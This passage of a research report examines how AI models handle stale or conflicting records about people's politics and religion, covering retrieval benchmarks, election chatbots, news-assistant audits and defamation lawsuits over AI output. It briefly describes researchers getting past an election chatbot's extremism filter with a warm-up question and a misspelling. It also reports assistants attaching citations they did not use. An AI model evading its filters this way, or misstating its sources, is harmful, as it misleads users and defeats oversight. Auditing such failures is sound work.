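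If recall is instead right 97 percent of the time, the same record adds 2.6 points and removes 7.3, so accuracy falls to about 92 percent. Deference lowers accuracy most where recall is best, such as for a party leader whose resignation made headlines before the model's training ended. Editors probably update a leader's record quickly, which limits the loss. For someone as obscure as Oldane, the record is still more likely than recall to be right.

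### Dates and expiry

The second measure shows whether a model relies less on a document after it expires. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. One date fell before the advice changed and the other after. If R is the share of answers that follow the old document, the measure is

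$$G = R(\text{still valid}) - R(\text{expired})$$

A model that follows the document only while it is valid scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
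| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first column are partly reasonable, because a document's age doesn't show that its advice has changed, and a model that never learned of the change has no grounds for rejecting the old advice. The large models evidently can apply an expiry date, but only if they are given one.

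In Wikidata, the end date qualifier is a stated expiry. A large model that reads "member of the Civic Union, 2014 to 2025" should recognize that the membership has ended, as long as its tool returns qualifiers. But a stale record such as Oldane's has no end date, so it belongs in the dates-only column, and the almost perfect results large models achieved with stated expiries don't apply to it.

Recognizing that a document may be old isn't enough to keep a model from answering wrongly either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When the prompt told it to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them. A note such as "source last checked in 2022" beside Oldane's membership might therefore change the model's answer less than a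 developer hopes.

Dates help more when the model has already learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four open-weight models named a former office-holder even though other prompts elicited the current one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt fixed 61 to 81 percent of these cases. This might also help a model recall Oldane's resignation, if its training text reported it.

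Ahmed and colleagues also tried to filter out old documents before the model read them. Their re-ranker takes the top four search results and gives each document the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + \frac{\text{replacement}}{10}$$

Similarity compares the embeddings of the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise.

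With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the share of correct answers that were overturned by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the share fell from 70 to 61 percent, so most correct answers were still overturned. Without dates, the re-ranker helped little or not at all, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document. Edit dates in Wikidata could mislead it in the same way, so a developer should use the date of the source instead.

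### An old statement beside a new one

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests party membership and eight other relations, such as sports teams, employers and heads of government. The benchmark has 892 facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, according to the dates in Wikidata. The questions are about the current value, such as which team someone plays for now. There are too few facts to score party membership separately.

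In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6 answered 468 questions from prompts that Murshed had built using hand-picked rules. The table shows the share of correct answers with and without the year beside each statement.

| Statements in the prompt | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, years | GLM, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 24.4% |
| Current only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
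| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 59.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 63.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Outdated only | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The last row describes Oldane's case, in which the database holds only the old membership. GLM recalled about a quarter of the answers with nothing to read, and one outdated statement reduced that to zero. Showing the year made no difference. (The facts stop in 2020, so the benchmark marks some newer answers wrong, but that can't explain the fall from 24 percent to zero.)

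When the prompt in Murshed's test contained both statements, showing the years repaired nearly all the damage. The model only had to pick the later of two dates. Dates alone changed little when Ahmed and colleagues gave the model one document and it had to judge whether that document had expired. For belief claims, this is a good reason to search for a second, newer source instead of trying to judge whether the only one is out of date. If the search finds Oldane's resignation statement with its date, the model will probably use it correctly.

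The order of the statements can matter as much as finding the right one. Qwen tended to follow whichever statement came last. Murshed sorted search results by date, newest first, which put the current statement first for 93 percent of questions, up from 46 percent. Qwen's accuracy without years then fell from 56 to 33 percent, because the outdated statements came after the current one. Reversing the order of the same results raised it to 70 percent. GLM depended less on order, and its accuracy rose slightly with the newest results first.

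Two other search methods returned the same top result for every question, but one also returned outdated versions below it. Qwen was right 98 percent of the time without the outdated versions and 33 percent of the time with them. A developer who checks only whether the search puts the current party first would therefore miss most of the problem. Sorting by date also worked much less well for facts with three or more successive values, which would include the party of a politician who keeps switching.

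### Retiring old statements automatically

Software can also remove the old statement when a new one arrives, but first it has to recognize that both describe the same fact. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) shows that text similarity is a poor test of this. In 98 labeled pairs, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original statement than restatements were (0.81 against 0.80). Changing one value is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence, so "Oldane belongs to the Civic Union" is very close to "Oldane belongs to the Green League".

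MemStrata, the memory product that Yadav develops, compares the subject and the property instead. If both match and the value differs, it retires the older statement. In tests on software facts, a small model that was required to answer gave the old value 15 to 40 percent of the time with ordinary retrieval and at most 3 percent of the time with MemStrata. The facts came from simple templates and had one value each, which suits the method. Wikidata's records already have a subject, property and value, so the same comparison would be easy to make there.

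The rule is less suitable for beliefs because it assumes that a new value replaces the old one. That is usually true of party membership but false for ideology, where "feminist" doesn't replace "socialist". A new statement about Oldane's faith may also describe the same faith in different words.

Statements can also arrive in the wrong order, for example when a volunteer in 2026 adds a claim from a 2019 biography. When Murshed made the old statement arrive last for half of the facts, the accuracy of the top result under one overwriting method fell from 97 to 49 percent. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date prevented the drop, provided the dates were right.

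A system can record that a statement has expired and still return it. In a test on a smaller set of 150 facts, the open-source memory system Graphiti marked most replaced statements as invalid, but its default search returned them alongside valid ones. Qwen answered 59 percent of the questions correctly from those results, and 89 percent when Murshed moved the valid statements to the top. Wikidata's "Get Statements" tool poses a similar risk because it omits end dates.

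Murshed tested ERASE, a method in which a model edits stored facts whenever a new one arrives. When Qwen decided what to edit, ERASE deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13 percent of facts no version remained in the search results.

LangMem, another memory system, used GLM to combine statements into short career histories. A quarter of the top results mentioned years after 2020, which the input didn't cover, so GLM had apparently added facts from its training data. In a record of a person's beliefs, that would mix sourced statements with guesses, with no way to tell them apart.

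### Which source prevails

When retrieved texts disagree about a person, the source of each text also affects how models answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of short tables about invented people, organizations, places and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or a profession. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

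All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked as having no source available. The record of Oldane's religion has no reference, so if the tool shows this and a sourced text disagrees with the record, the model should lean toward the text. This preference may not help if the unsourced record is the only evidence.

The models' ranking of sources is a bigger problem for a policy of deferring to the person. Overall, they preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. That order makes sense for most facts about other people but is wrong for a person's own creed or opinions. However, the individuals in the experiment had no personal connection to the facts, so the results don't show how models treat someone who describes her own beliefs.

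Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences, making models favor it over a claim from a more credible source. If five websites copy a guess about Oldane's faith from the same profile, a model could give the guess more weight than one accurate source. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79 percent with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the models' original preferences between sources.

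Most of the models rarely abstained, even when nothing in the prompt favored either table. When the prompt offered "Can't be answered" as a third option and gave no sources, two of the OLMo-2 models assigned that option an average probability of 0.2 percent. Qwen2.5-32B assigned it 59 percent, the highest of any model. Adding sources made little difference for most models. A developer who wants a model to decline when two records conflict will probably have to train or instruct it to do so.

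Suppose a search on Oldane's party returns an official biography that names the Civic Union, three websites that copied it, and her own post about leaving. The biography has the advantage of coming from an institution, and its claim appears four times, but the post is newer and is better evidence. Software could make a model more likely to rely on the post by counting the biography and its copies as one source, showing the date of each text, and marking the post as Oldane's own statement.

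## Studies of deployed assistants that look things up

The models in *Polistemics* scored 97 percent when researchers put a party's own passage in the prompt. An assistant in everyday use has to find that passage itself, and chatbots built to report party positions did much worse in 2025. Studies of news assistants help explain why. This evidence concerns parties, quotations and office-holders more than individuals' opinions, and none of it covers claims about a person's religion.

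### Election chatbots and official party positions

Before the German federal election of February 2025, two websites offered voters chatbots that answered questions about party platforms. Wahl.Chat combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with text from party manifestos and web results from Perplexity. WAHLWEISE used Meta's Llama, also with retrieval. Both promised neutral information.

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compared the chatbots' answers with the positions that parties gave in the Wahl-O-Mat voting guide. Each chatbot got 380 questions, which covered five parties and all 38 statements in the guide. Each question had two versions, one that offered "neutral" as an option and one that asked only whether the party agreed.

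Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's in 25 percent of cases and WAHLWEISE's in 54 percent. Not all of these mismatches were false answers. Only 5.5 percent of Wahl.Chat's answers, or 21 of 380, gave the opposite of the party's position. In the other mismatches, either the chatbot or the party was neutral. For WAHLWEISE, refusals and "no clear stance" also counted as neutral, so a chatbot that sensibly declined to guess would have scored badly.

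Whether Wahl.Chat was worth using depends on how the neutral answers are scored. With the decision rule's penalty of 9, it averages −1.5 points per question if every mismatch is an error. If only the opposite answers are errors and neutral mismatches score zero, it averages about 0.25. The second figure is generous, because in some mismatches Wahl.Chat may have attributed a firm view to a party that had declined to take one.

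Answers that were the opposite of a party's stated position often came from inference. For example, the liberal FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the party favors openness to different technologies and emissions trading, and so might oppose such systems. When the researchers asked for a yes or no, the chatbot gave the same reasoning but put "No" in front of it, so a user who read only the first word would not have known that the answer was a guess.

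WAHLWEISE was more sensitive to wording. For 99 of the 190 pairs of party and statement, it reported agreement or neutrality when the question offered a neutral option, and disagreement when it didn't; no pair changed in the opposite direction. For example, the Social Democrats' manifesto explicitly backed continued military support for Ukraine, but WAHLWEISE answered that the party had no clear position when the neutral option was offered. Without that option, it answered that the party disagreed, on the grounds that the manifesto took no clear position. An assistant could likewise misread the gap on nuclear power in Oldane's entry as disagreement.

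A question can also presuppose that it has an answer. WAHLWEISE blocked most questions that named extremist groups, but the researchers got past the filter by asking about education first. They then asked, with a misspelling, which party most likely represented the values of the "Free National Socialists". The chatbot named the FDP, citing its liberal outlook and association with free thinking. With a longer chat history and slightly different capitalization, it answered that no party fitted. A user who asks which extremist movement a politician is closest to could get a similarly invented link.

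These were two small projects, and Dormuth and colleagues finished the main comparison within a week of the voting guide's release. When they repeated some questions days later, they couldn't reproduce all the results, especially for Wahl.Chat. The manifestos may also not have covered every statement in the guide. In such a case, the best answer is that the materials contain no explicit position. Wahl.Chat gave this answer on its second attempt at a question about the Greens and tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but two days earlier it had suggested that the party was probably against abolishing them.

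### The broadcasters' study

A mismatch with the voting guide doesn't show what went wrong. WAHLWEISE may have found the wrong source instead of the Social Democrats' passage on Ukraine, misread the right passage, or answered from memory and cited a manifesto it hadn't used. It helps to distinguish these faults because a developer would have to fix each one differently.

The largest collection of examples comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own material where possible, and journalists graded 2,709 answers. The last column shows how much the results varied among the broadcasters.

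| Significant problem | Share of answers | Range among broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26–67% |
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% | 14–51% |
| Inaccuracy | 20% | 8–40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Inaccurate quotation (of the 1,053 answers with one) | 12% | 2–25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |

The ranges are wide partly because each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, and partly because some graded more strictly than others. The graders also worked for the organizations whose material was at stake, one of which is suing OpenAI. But readers can check many of the errors against the cited pages without relying on the graders' standards.

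The assistants had more trouble with a question about a contested label than with one about a biographical fact. Excluding sourcing problems, 40 percent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 14 percent of answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?" The Orbán question is closer to asking whether Oldane is a socialist, since the answer depends on who applies the label and why. The size of the gap means little because the comparison uses only one question of each type.

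The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters had added. The EBU cites a similar trend from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In its tests, chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained web search. Search may therefore lead some models to answer questions they would decline if answering from memory, since a search nearly always returns something.

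### Finding the wrong source

When Radio France asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini's answer presented material from a satirical radio segment as reporting. The answer also included the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists, credited to a Wikipedia page but without a link. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled newspaper article, so a user would have had trouble finding out whose opinion it was.

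Old sources caused errors too. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, more than five weeks after his death.

Finding a newer source would not have prevented all of these errors. Copilot called Francis the current pope and also gave the date he died, citing the same Wikipedia article for both. In the experiments in the last section, large models almost always recognized that a document had expired when told so in the prompt. Copilot's answer suggests that a deployed assistant can still fail to recognize outdated information, even when it gives the end date itself.

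### Misreading the right source

The simplest misreading is a changed quotation. The BBC quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker.

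Such errors matter for a policy of reporting people's own words, because quotation marks lead users to trust the wording. About one in eight answers with a quotation had a significant problem with the quotation, ranging from 4 percent for Copilot to 20 percent for Gemini. Software could catch most altered and invented quotations by checking that the exact words appear on the cited page, but it would miss the Zelensky error because the words were genuine.

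Attribution drift is a less visible misreading, in which a model states as fact an opinion that the source attributes to someone. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found it when they tested tools that journalists use to search document collections. They gathered 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (Google's tool for questioning one's own documents). Each tool received samples of 10 and 100 documents, and the two Google tools also received all 300.

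Of the 40 answers, 30 percent contained at least one claim that the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. The tools rarely invented people or numbers, though several of the errors involved fabricated quotations. More often, they presented a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers as undisputed fact, or stated a source's worry as their own claim. They also hedged claims with phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who held that view.

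The models also added unsupported claims about a document's purpose, its audience and what speakers intended. For belief claims, this is the more worrying error. If Oldane votes against a reactor and the model adds that she wanted to win back rural voters, it has given her a motive that appears in no source. The claim will also sound plausible, so a user is unlikely to check it.

Hagar and colleagues describe their results as directional. One author graded every answer, and all the documents concerned one topic. NotebookLM gave only two faulty answers out of 15, but four more would have erased its lead over the others.

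Attribution drift can affect a belief claim in two ways. If Oldane says that reactors are unsafe and the model writes "reactors are unsafe", the user learns nothing about her and may take her opinion for a fact. If a columnist calls her a socialist and the model writes "Oldane is a socialist", the columnist's opinion becomes a claim about her beliefs, and she is the one harmed. The broadcasters' study has examples similar to both. Copilot stated a politician's praise of NATO, taken from an interview, as fact. Gemini, asked about Orbán, listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, when SVT had only reported what critics said.

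Assistants can also misread a search that finds nothing. Perplexity found no mention of Musk's gesture in a Georgian broadcaster's material and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given a Nazi salute.

### Citing a source that the model didn't use

Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called some references "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look researched without supporting it. Gemini produced the most. In 54 percent of its answers, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above five links that all led elsewhere. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of answers. The EBU suggests that the request to use a broadcaster's material may have caused these claims. If so, the rate would be lower in ordinary use.

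When a link doesn't support its claim, the model may have misread the source or added the link without using it, and a reader can't tell which. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a model can also answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. Checking the link won't reveal this, because the document supports the claim even though it had no influence on the answer.

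An assistant can appear to defer to a record while answering from memory. Suppose it recalls that Oldane belongs to the Civic Union and cites her Wikidata entry, which lists the same party. An editor then adds her resignation to the entry, but the assistant continues to name the Civic Union and cite the same link. Researchers can detect this by changing the document and checking whether the answer changes, as they did in the conflict experiments. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial assistant because they don't control what it retrieves.

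### Have assistants improved since 2025?

The BBC had run a similar study six months before the joint one. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 percent. The first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may be larger.

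All of these products have since changed, but no one seems to have repeated the study as broadly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. At that time, 10 percent of people in an international survey used chatbots for news.

The nearest successor is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested six models instructed to cite their sources. They linked to at least one page in 85 to 98 percent of answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, whereas its predecessor in the broadcasters' study gave no link to specific content in 42 percent of answers. This comparison is only rough because the questions and instructions differed. Models that cited pages more often weren't always more accurate. GPT-5 cited a page in 98 percent of answers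 and was 85 percent accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85 percent and was 94 percent accurate. A developer therefore can't treat a link as a sign that a claim about someone's beliefs is reliable.

Evidence on the choice of sources is mixed. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. People have sued Google for defamation over these summaries. A month later, Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported that assistants still drew on Russian state outlets. These findings are compatible because an assistant may cite a state outlet while rejecting its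 story. Widely debunked stories are also easier to check than a false claim about a backbencher's faith, for which nobody will have published a correction.

### Why these studies can't measure the value of a database

None of these studies compares a structured record with prose. The assistants searched manifestos, news articles, court filings and web pages. When they relied on Wikipedia, they cited its articles rather than Wikidata's records. Wikipedia supplied 58 percent of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to Radio-Canada.

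The products also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. In Hagar and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages, while Gemini received every document in its prompt. The products also ran on different models with different hidden settings. NotebookLM's lower error rate could come from its built-in citations, as the researchers suggest, or from any of these differences. *Polistemics* raises a similar problem with earlier election audits, which tested the search and the model together. Measuring the effect of a structured source would require giving one model the same fact as a record and as prose, with everything else unchanged.

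The Wahl-O-Mat is close to such a source, since it stores a party, a statement and a stance. A chatbot that looked up its answers there would have matched the official positions every time, but only because Dormuth and colleagues graded against the same table. The comparison still shows what happens when a system reconstructs a position from prose even though a clear official answer exists. For parties, a developer should use the table. Oldane has never filled in such a questionnaire, so a system describing her beliefs has only prose to work from.

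A record would probably prevent some misreadings, because a single value is hard to misquote. But it doesn't correct attribution drift that happened before the assistant retrieved the record. If an editor reads a columnist's description of Oldane and enters "socialism" under political ideology, the value doesn't mention the columnist. The assistant can then copy the record perfectly and still present one person's opinion as Oldane's belief, unless it also retrieves and reads the reference.

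## Defamation and data protection cases

American defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputations. European data protection law restricts almost any use of information about a person's politics or religion, even when the information is true. A company that defers to an accurate record could therefore be safe from American defamation claims but still violate European data protection law.

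None of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots is mainly about anyone's faith or opinions. The closest allegations are that Google's AI linked a conservative activist to a white supremacist and placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

### When a false belief claim is defamatory

To win a defamation case in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, communicated it to somebody else, was at fault, and caused harm. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that an answer to a single chatbot user may be enough to meet the communication requirement, which lawyers call "publication".

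Most false claims about a person's beliefs don't damage their reputation. If an assistant calls Oldane a Methodist when she is a Lutheran, few people will think less of her, though many would if it called her a member of a neo-Nazi party. Defamation law therefore gives a developer little reason to get most people's religion right.

The statement must also make a factual claim. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), a plaintiff suing over a matter of public concern must show that the statement can be proved false and that a reasonable audience would take it as factual. Starting with "in my opinion" doesn't protect a speaker who implies a false fact.

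Courts have treated some political labels as statements of fact, but not others. A magazine called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", and in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) the Supreme Court found no basis for either label. Gertz eventually won $400,000, though the magazine had also falsely implied that he had a criminal record. In Buckley v. Littell (1976), a federal appeals court held that terms such as "fascist", applied to the commentator William F. Buckley, were too imprecise in political debate to be statements of fact.

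By the reasoning in Buckley, "Oldane is an extremist" is probably an opinion. "Oldane belongs to an extremist group" is closer to a fact, and naming the group makes it one, because the group either counts her as a member or doesn't. Context matters too, because readers of a newspaper column know they are reading an opinion. If attribution drift removes the columnist's name from an assistant's answer, the assistant's users may reasonably take "extremist" as fact, and Oldane can then sue over a statement that was safe to publish as an opinion.

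The fault that a plaintiff has to prove depends on how prominent they are. Public officials and public figures must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. Techdirt, a technology and law blog, reported on July 1, 2026 that the Supreme Court had declined to hear an appeal in which the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had hoped to overturn this rule. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove what the responsible people there knew. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, makes this point about Google, explaining that the company itself must have the knowledge, not just its AI.

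A private individual usually has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. "No intent is required," the media lawyer Bernie Rhodes told The Daily Upside (2025). The people about whom models have the least information can therefore sue most easily. Unlike Oldane, who is a legislator, a school caretaker whom an assistant falsely placed in a hate group would not have to prove actual malice.

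### What plaintiffs have alleged and courts have ruled

| Case | Court and date of ruling | Alleged output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia Superior Court, May 19, 2025 | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Two publishers v. Google | Munich Regional Court, May 28, 2026 | The companies had ties to scams | Preliminary injunction against Google |
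| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware Superior Court, July 24, 2026 | An activist had committed sexual assault and joined the Capitol riot, among other claims | Case may proceed |
| Keene v. Google | Federal court in Illinois, September 14, 2026 | An author was serving life in prison | Case may proceed on three of four statements |

Only Walters ended in a final judgment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes it as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot output. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up.

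Walters lost on every element the court examined. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports the judge's holding that a reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read several disclaimers, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's cutoff date. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its profession, and the judge rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. OpenAI's expert gave unrebutted testimony that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

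Walters had objected to relying on disclaimers at all. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his description of OpenAI as "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a story after saying it may not be true. The objection has some force, since users can't tell from a blanket warning which claims to doubt. But his own case was a poor test of it, because the only identified recipient hadn't been fooled.

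In Jimmy Keene's case, readers had less reason to be suspicious. Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. He alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for his net worth saw an AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results, that described him as serving life without parole. One version said he had murdered three women. Each summary credited and linked to a Wikipedia article that, he alleges, contained no such claim.

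Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling. Google argued that its disclaimer made clear that the summaries might contain mistakes. Durkin declined to consider the disclaimer at this stage, because the complaint didn't mention one and none appeared in test searches run by Keene's lawyer. Google also argued that users could have checked the link. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would have no reason to, and that citing an outside source makes a summary look like verified fact. He dismissed the claim over only one statement, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which was much closer to the truth than the others.

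Durkin distinguished Walters because a person who looks up someone's net worth on a search engine wants facts, whereas Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work. A chatbot that searches Wikidata falls between the two. The more its developer advertises that it looks things up, the harder it is to argue that nobody would take its answers as fact.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). It alleges that false summaries continued until late September, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene is a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. He argues that Google had notice, saying he complained three times from May 2025 onward and that Google apologized but then failed to fix the problem. Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported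 on it on October 15.

### Starbuck's theory of malice

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, also relies on notice, but he goes further, alleging that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage people with whom its executives disagree politically. His evidence for this is text to that effect generated by Google's AI.

Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, traces the dispute to December 2023, when Starbuck discovered that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. She later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. In 2025 Starbuck sent Google's legal department two letters, the second on August 12. The first of the 22 statements he is suing over came two days later, and the last came on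 October 17.

Those 22 statements mostly allege crimes and sexual misconduct. Four place Starbuck at the Capitol riot, which is a claim about his actions, though it implies something about his politics. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google might be liable for the link to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. But Starbuck uses Bard's statements as evidence that Google knew about the problem and, as Judge Meghan Adams notes, isn't suing over them.

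Adams refused to dismiss the case, mainly because Delaware law requires only that a plaintiff could possibly succeed. She called the theory that Google's AI might understand its own design and have described it accurately "sensational", but accepted it for now. She also accepted for now that the AI might be right in its statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck wants the court to believe the AI on this and disbelieve it on everything else.

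The objection is fair, because a chatbot that invents criminal records can just as easily invent a confession or a user count, and leading questions make that more likely. The letters are much stronger evidence. If the letters identified the false statements and reached people who could have stopped them, Starbuck may be able to show knowledge without proving a political plot. Adams hadn't seen the letters, and she left open whether the legal department includes the people responsible for the AI's output.

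### How little the cases show about frequency

American plaintiffs had filed nine such claims by June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). This count is almost no guide to how often assistants make false claims about people, because most people never learn what an assistant has said about them, and many who do can't afford a lawyer. Ed Hope, a British doctor, responded with a video when, by his account, Google's AI falsely stated that a regulator had suspended him for selling sick notes. The incident is known because he made the video and Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reported on it.

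The cases are also a skewed sample of assistants' errors. False accusations of crime reach court because they damage reputations, but an assistant could give the wrong religion for thousands of people without anyone suing. The 22 statements in Starbuck's complaint don't show that ordinary users often received them, because nobody has published how many questions it took to produce them. Measuring error rates requires tests with a known number of questions.

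As of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's output, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, citing The Wall Street Journal. The first award may go to a less famous plaintiff. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google over AI output, and as a private business it may not need to prove actual malice. Reason's *Large Libel Models* notes that a federal court sent a Minnesota business's suit back to state court after Google missed a deadline.

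### Does deference lower the risk of a lawsuit?

Most of the alleged errors in these cases were not in the sources. Keene says Wikipedia's article never mentioned a life sentence, and Starbuck says Google's AI fabricated its sources. The plaintiff in an earlier suit, Battle v. Microsoft, alleged that an AI had merged documents about two people with similar names. A system that found the right database item and copied its values would have avoided all of these errors.

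Copying a record faithfully also helps prevent overstatement. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X because their AI products allegedly reported that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. The Volokh Conspiracy observes that "according to the SEC" would have been accurate. A record that stores who made each claim would make it easier to avoid attributing the SEC's accusation to the court, provided that the assistant reads the reference.

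Looking something up is also evidence of care. In Walters, OpenAI won on fault partly because nobody contradicted its account of the precautions it took. Newspapers have long had a similar defense in many states, where an editor who reprints a reputable news agency's report with no reason to doubt it isn't negligent. A developer could argue that consulting a database is the same sort of precaution. That argument is weaker if the database is Wikidata, which accepts unreferenced statements from anyone, while a news agency has paid editors. It is weakest when the developer's software could have detected that a claim had no reference but didn't check.

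The main legal argument against deference is that American law generally treats someone who repeats a libel as if they had made it up. Quoting Wikidata accurately wouldn't by itself protect a newspaper that printed "Wikidata lists her as a member of a neo-Nazi party." The privilege for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings would cover a faithful summary of the ruling about Grybniak, but not a summary of a Wikidata entry, because a database edited by volunteers isn't an official proceeding.

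Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating online services as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a search engine can link to a libel without being liable for it. Gray and Block (2024), in *Beyond the Search Bar*, describe how chatbots blur the line between a search engine and a creator of content. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that Section 230 doesn't cover what an AI generates. In Starbuck, Google based its motion to dismiss on arguments about publication, malice and damages, not on Section 230.

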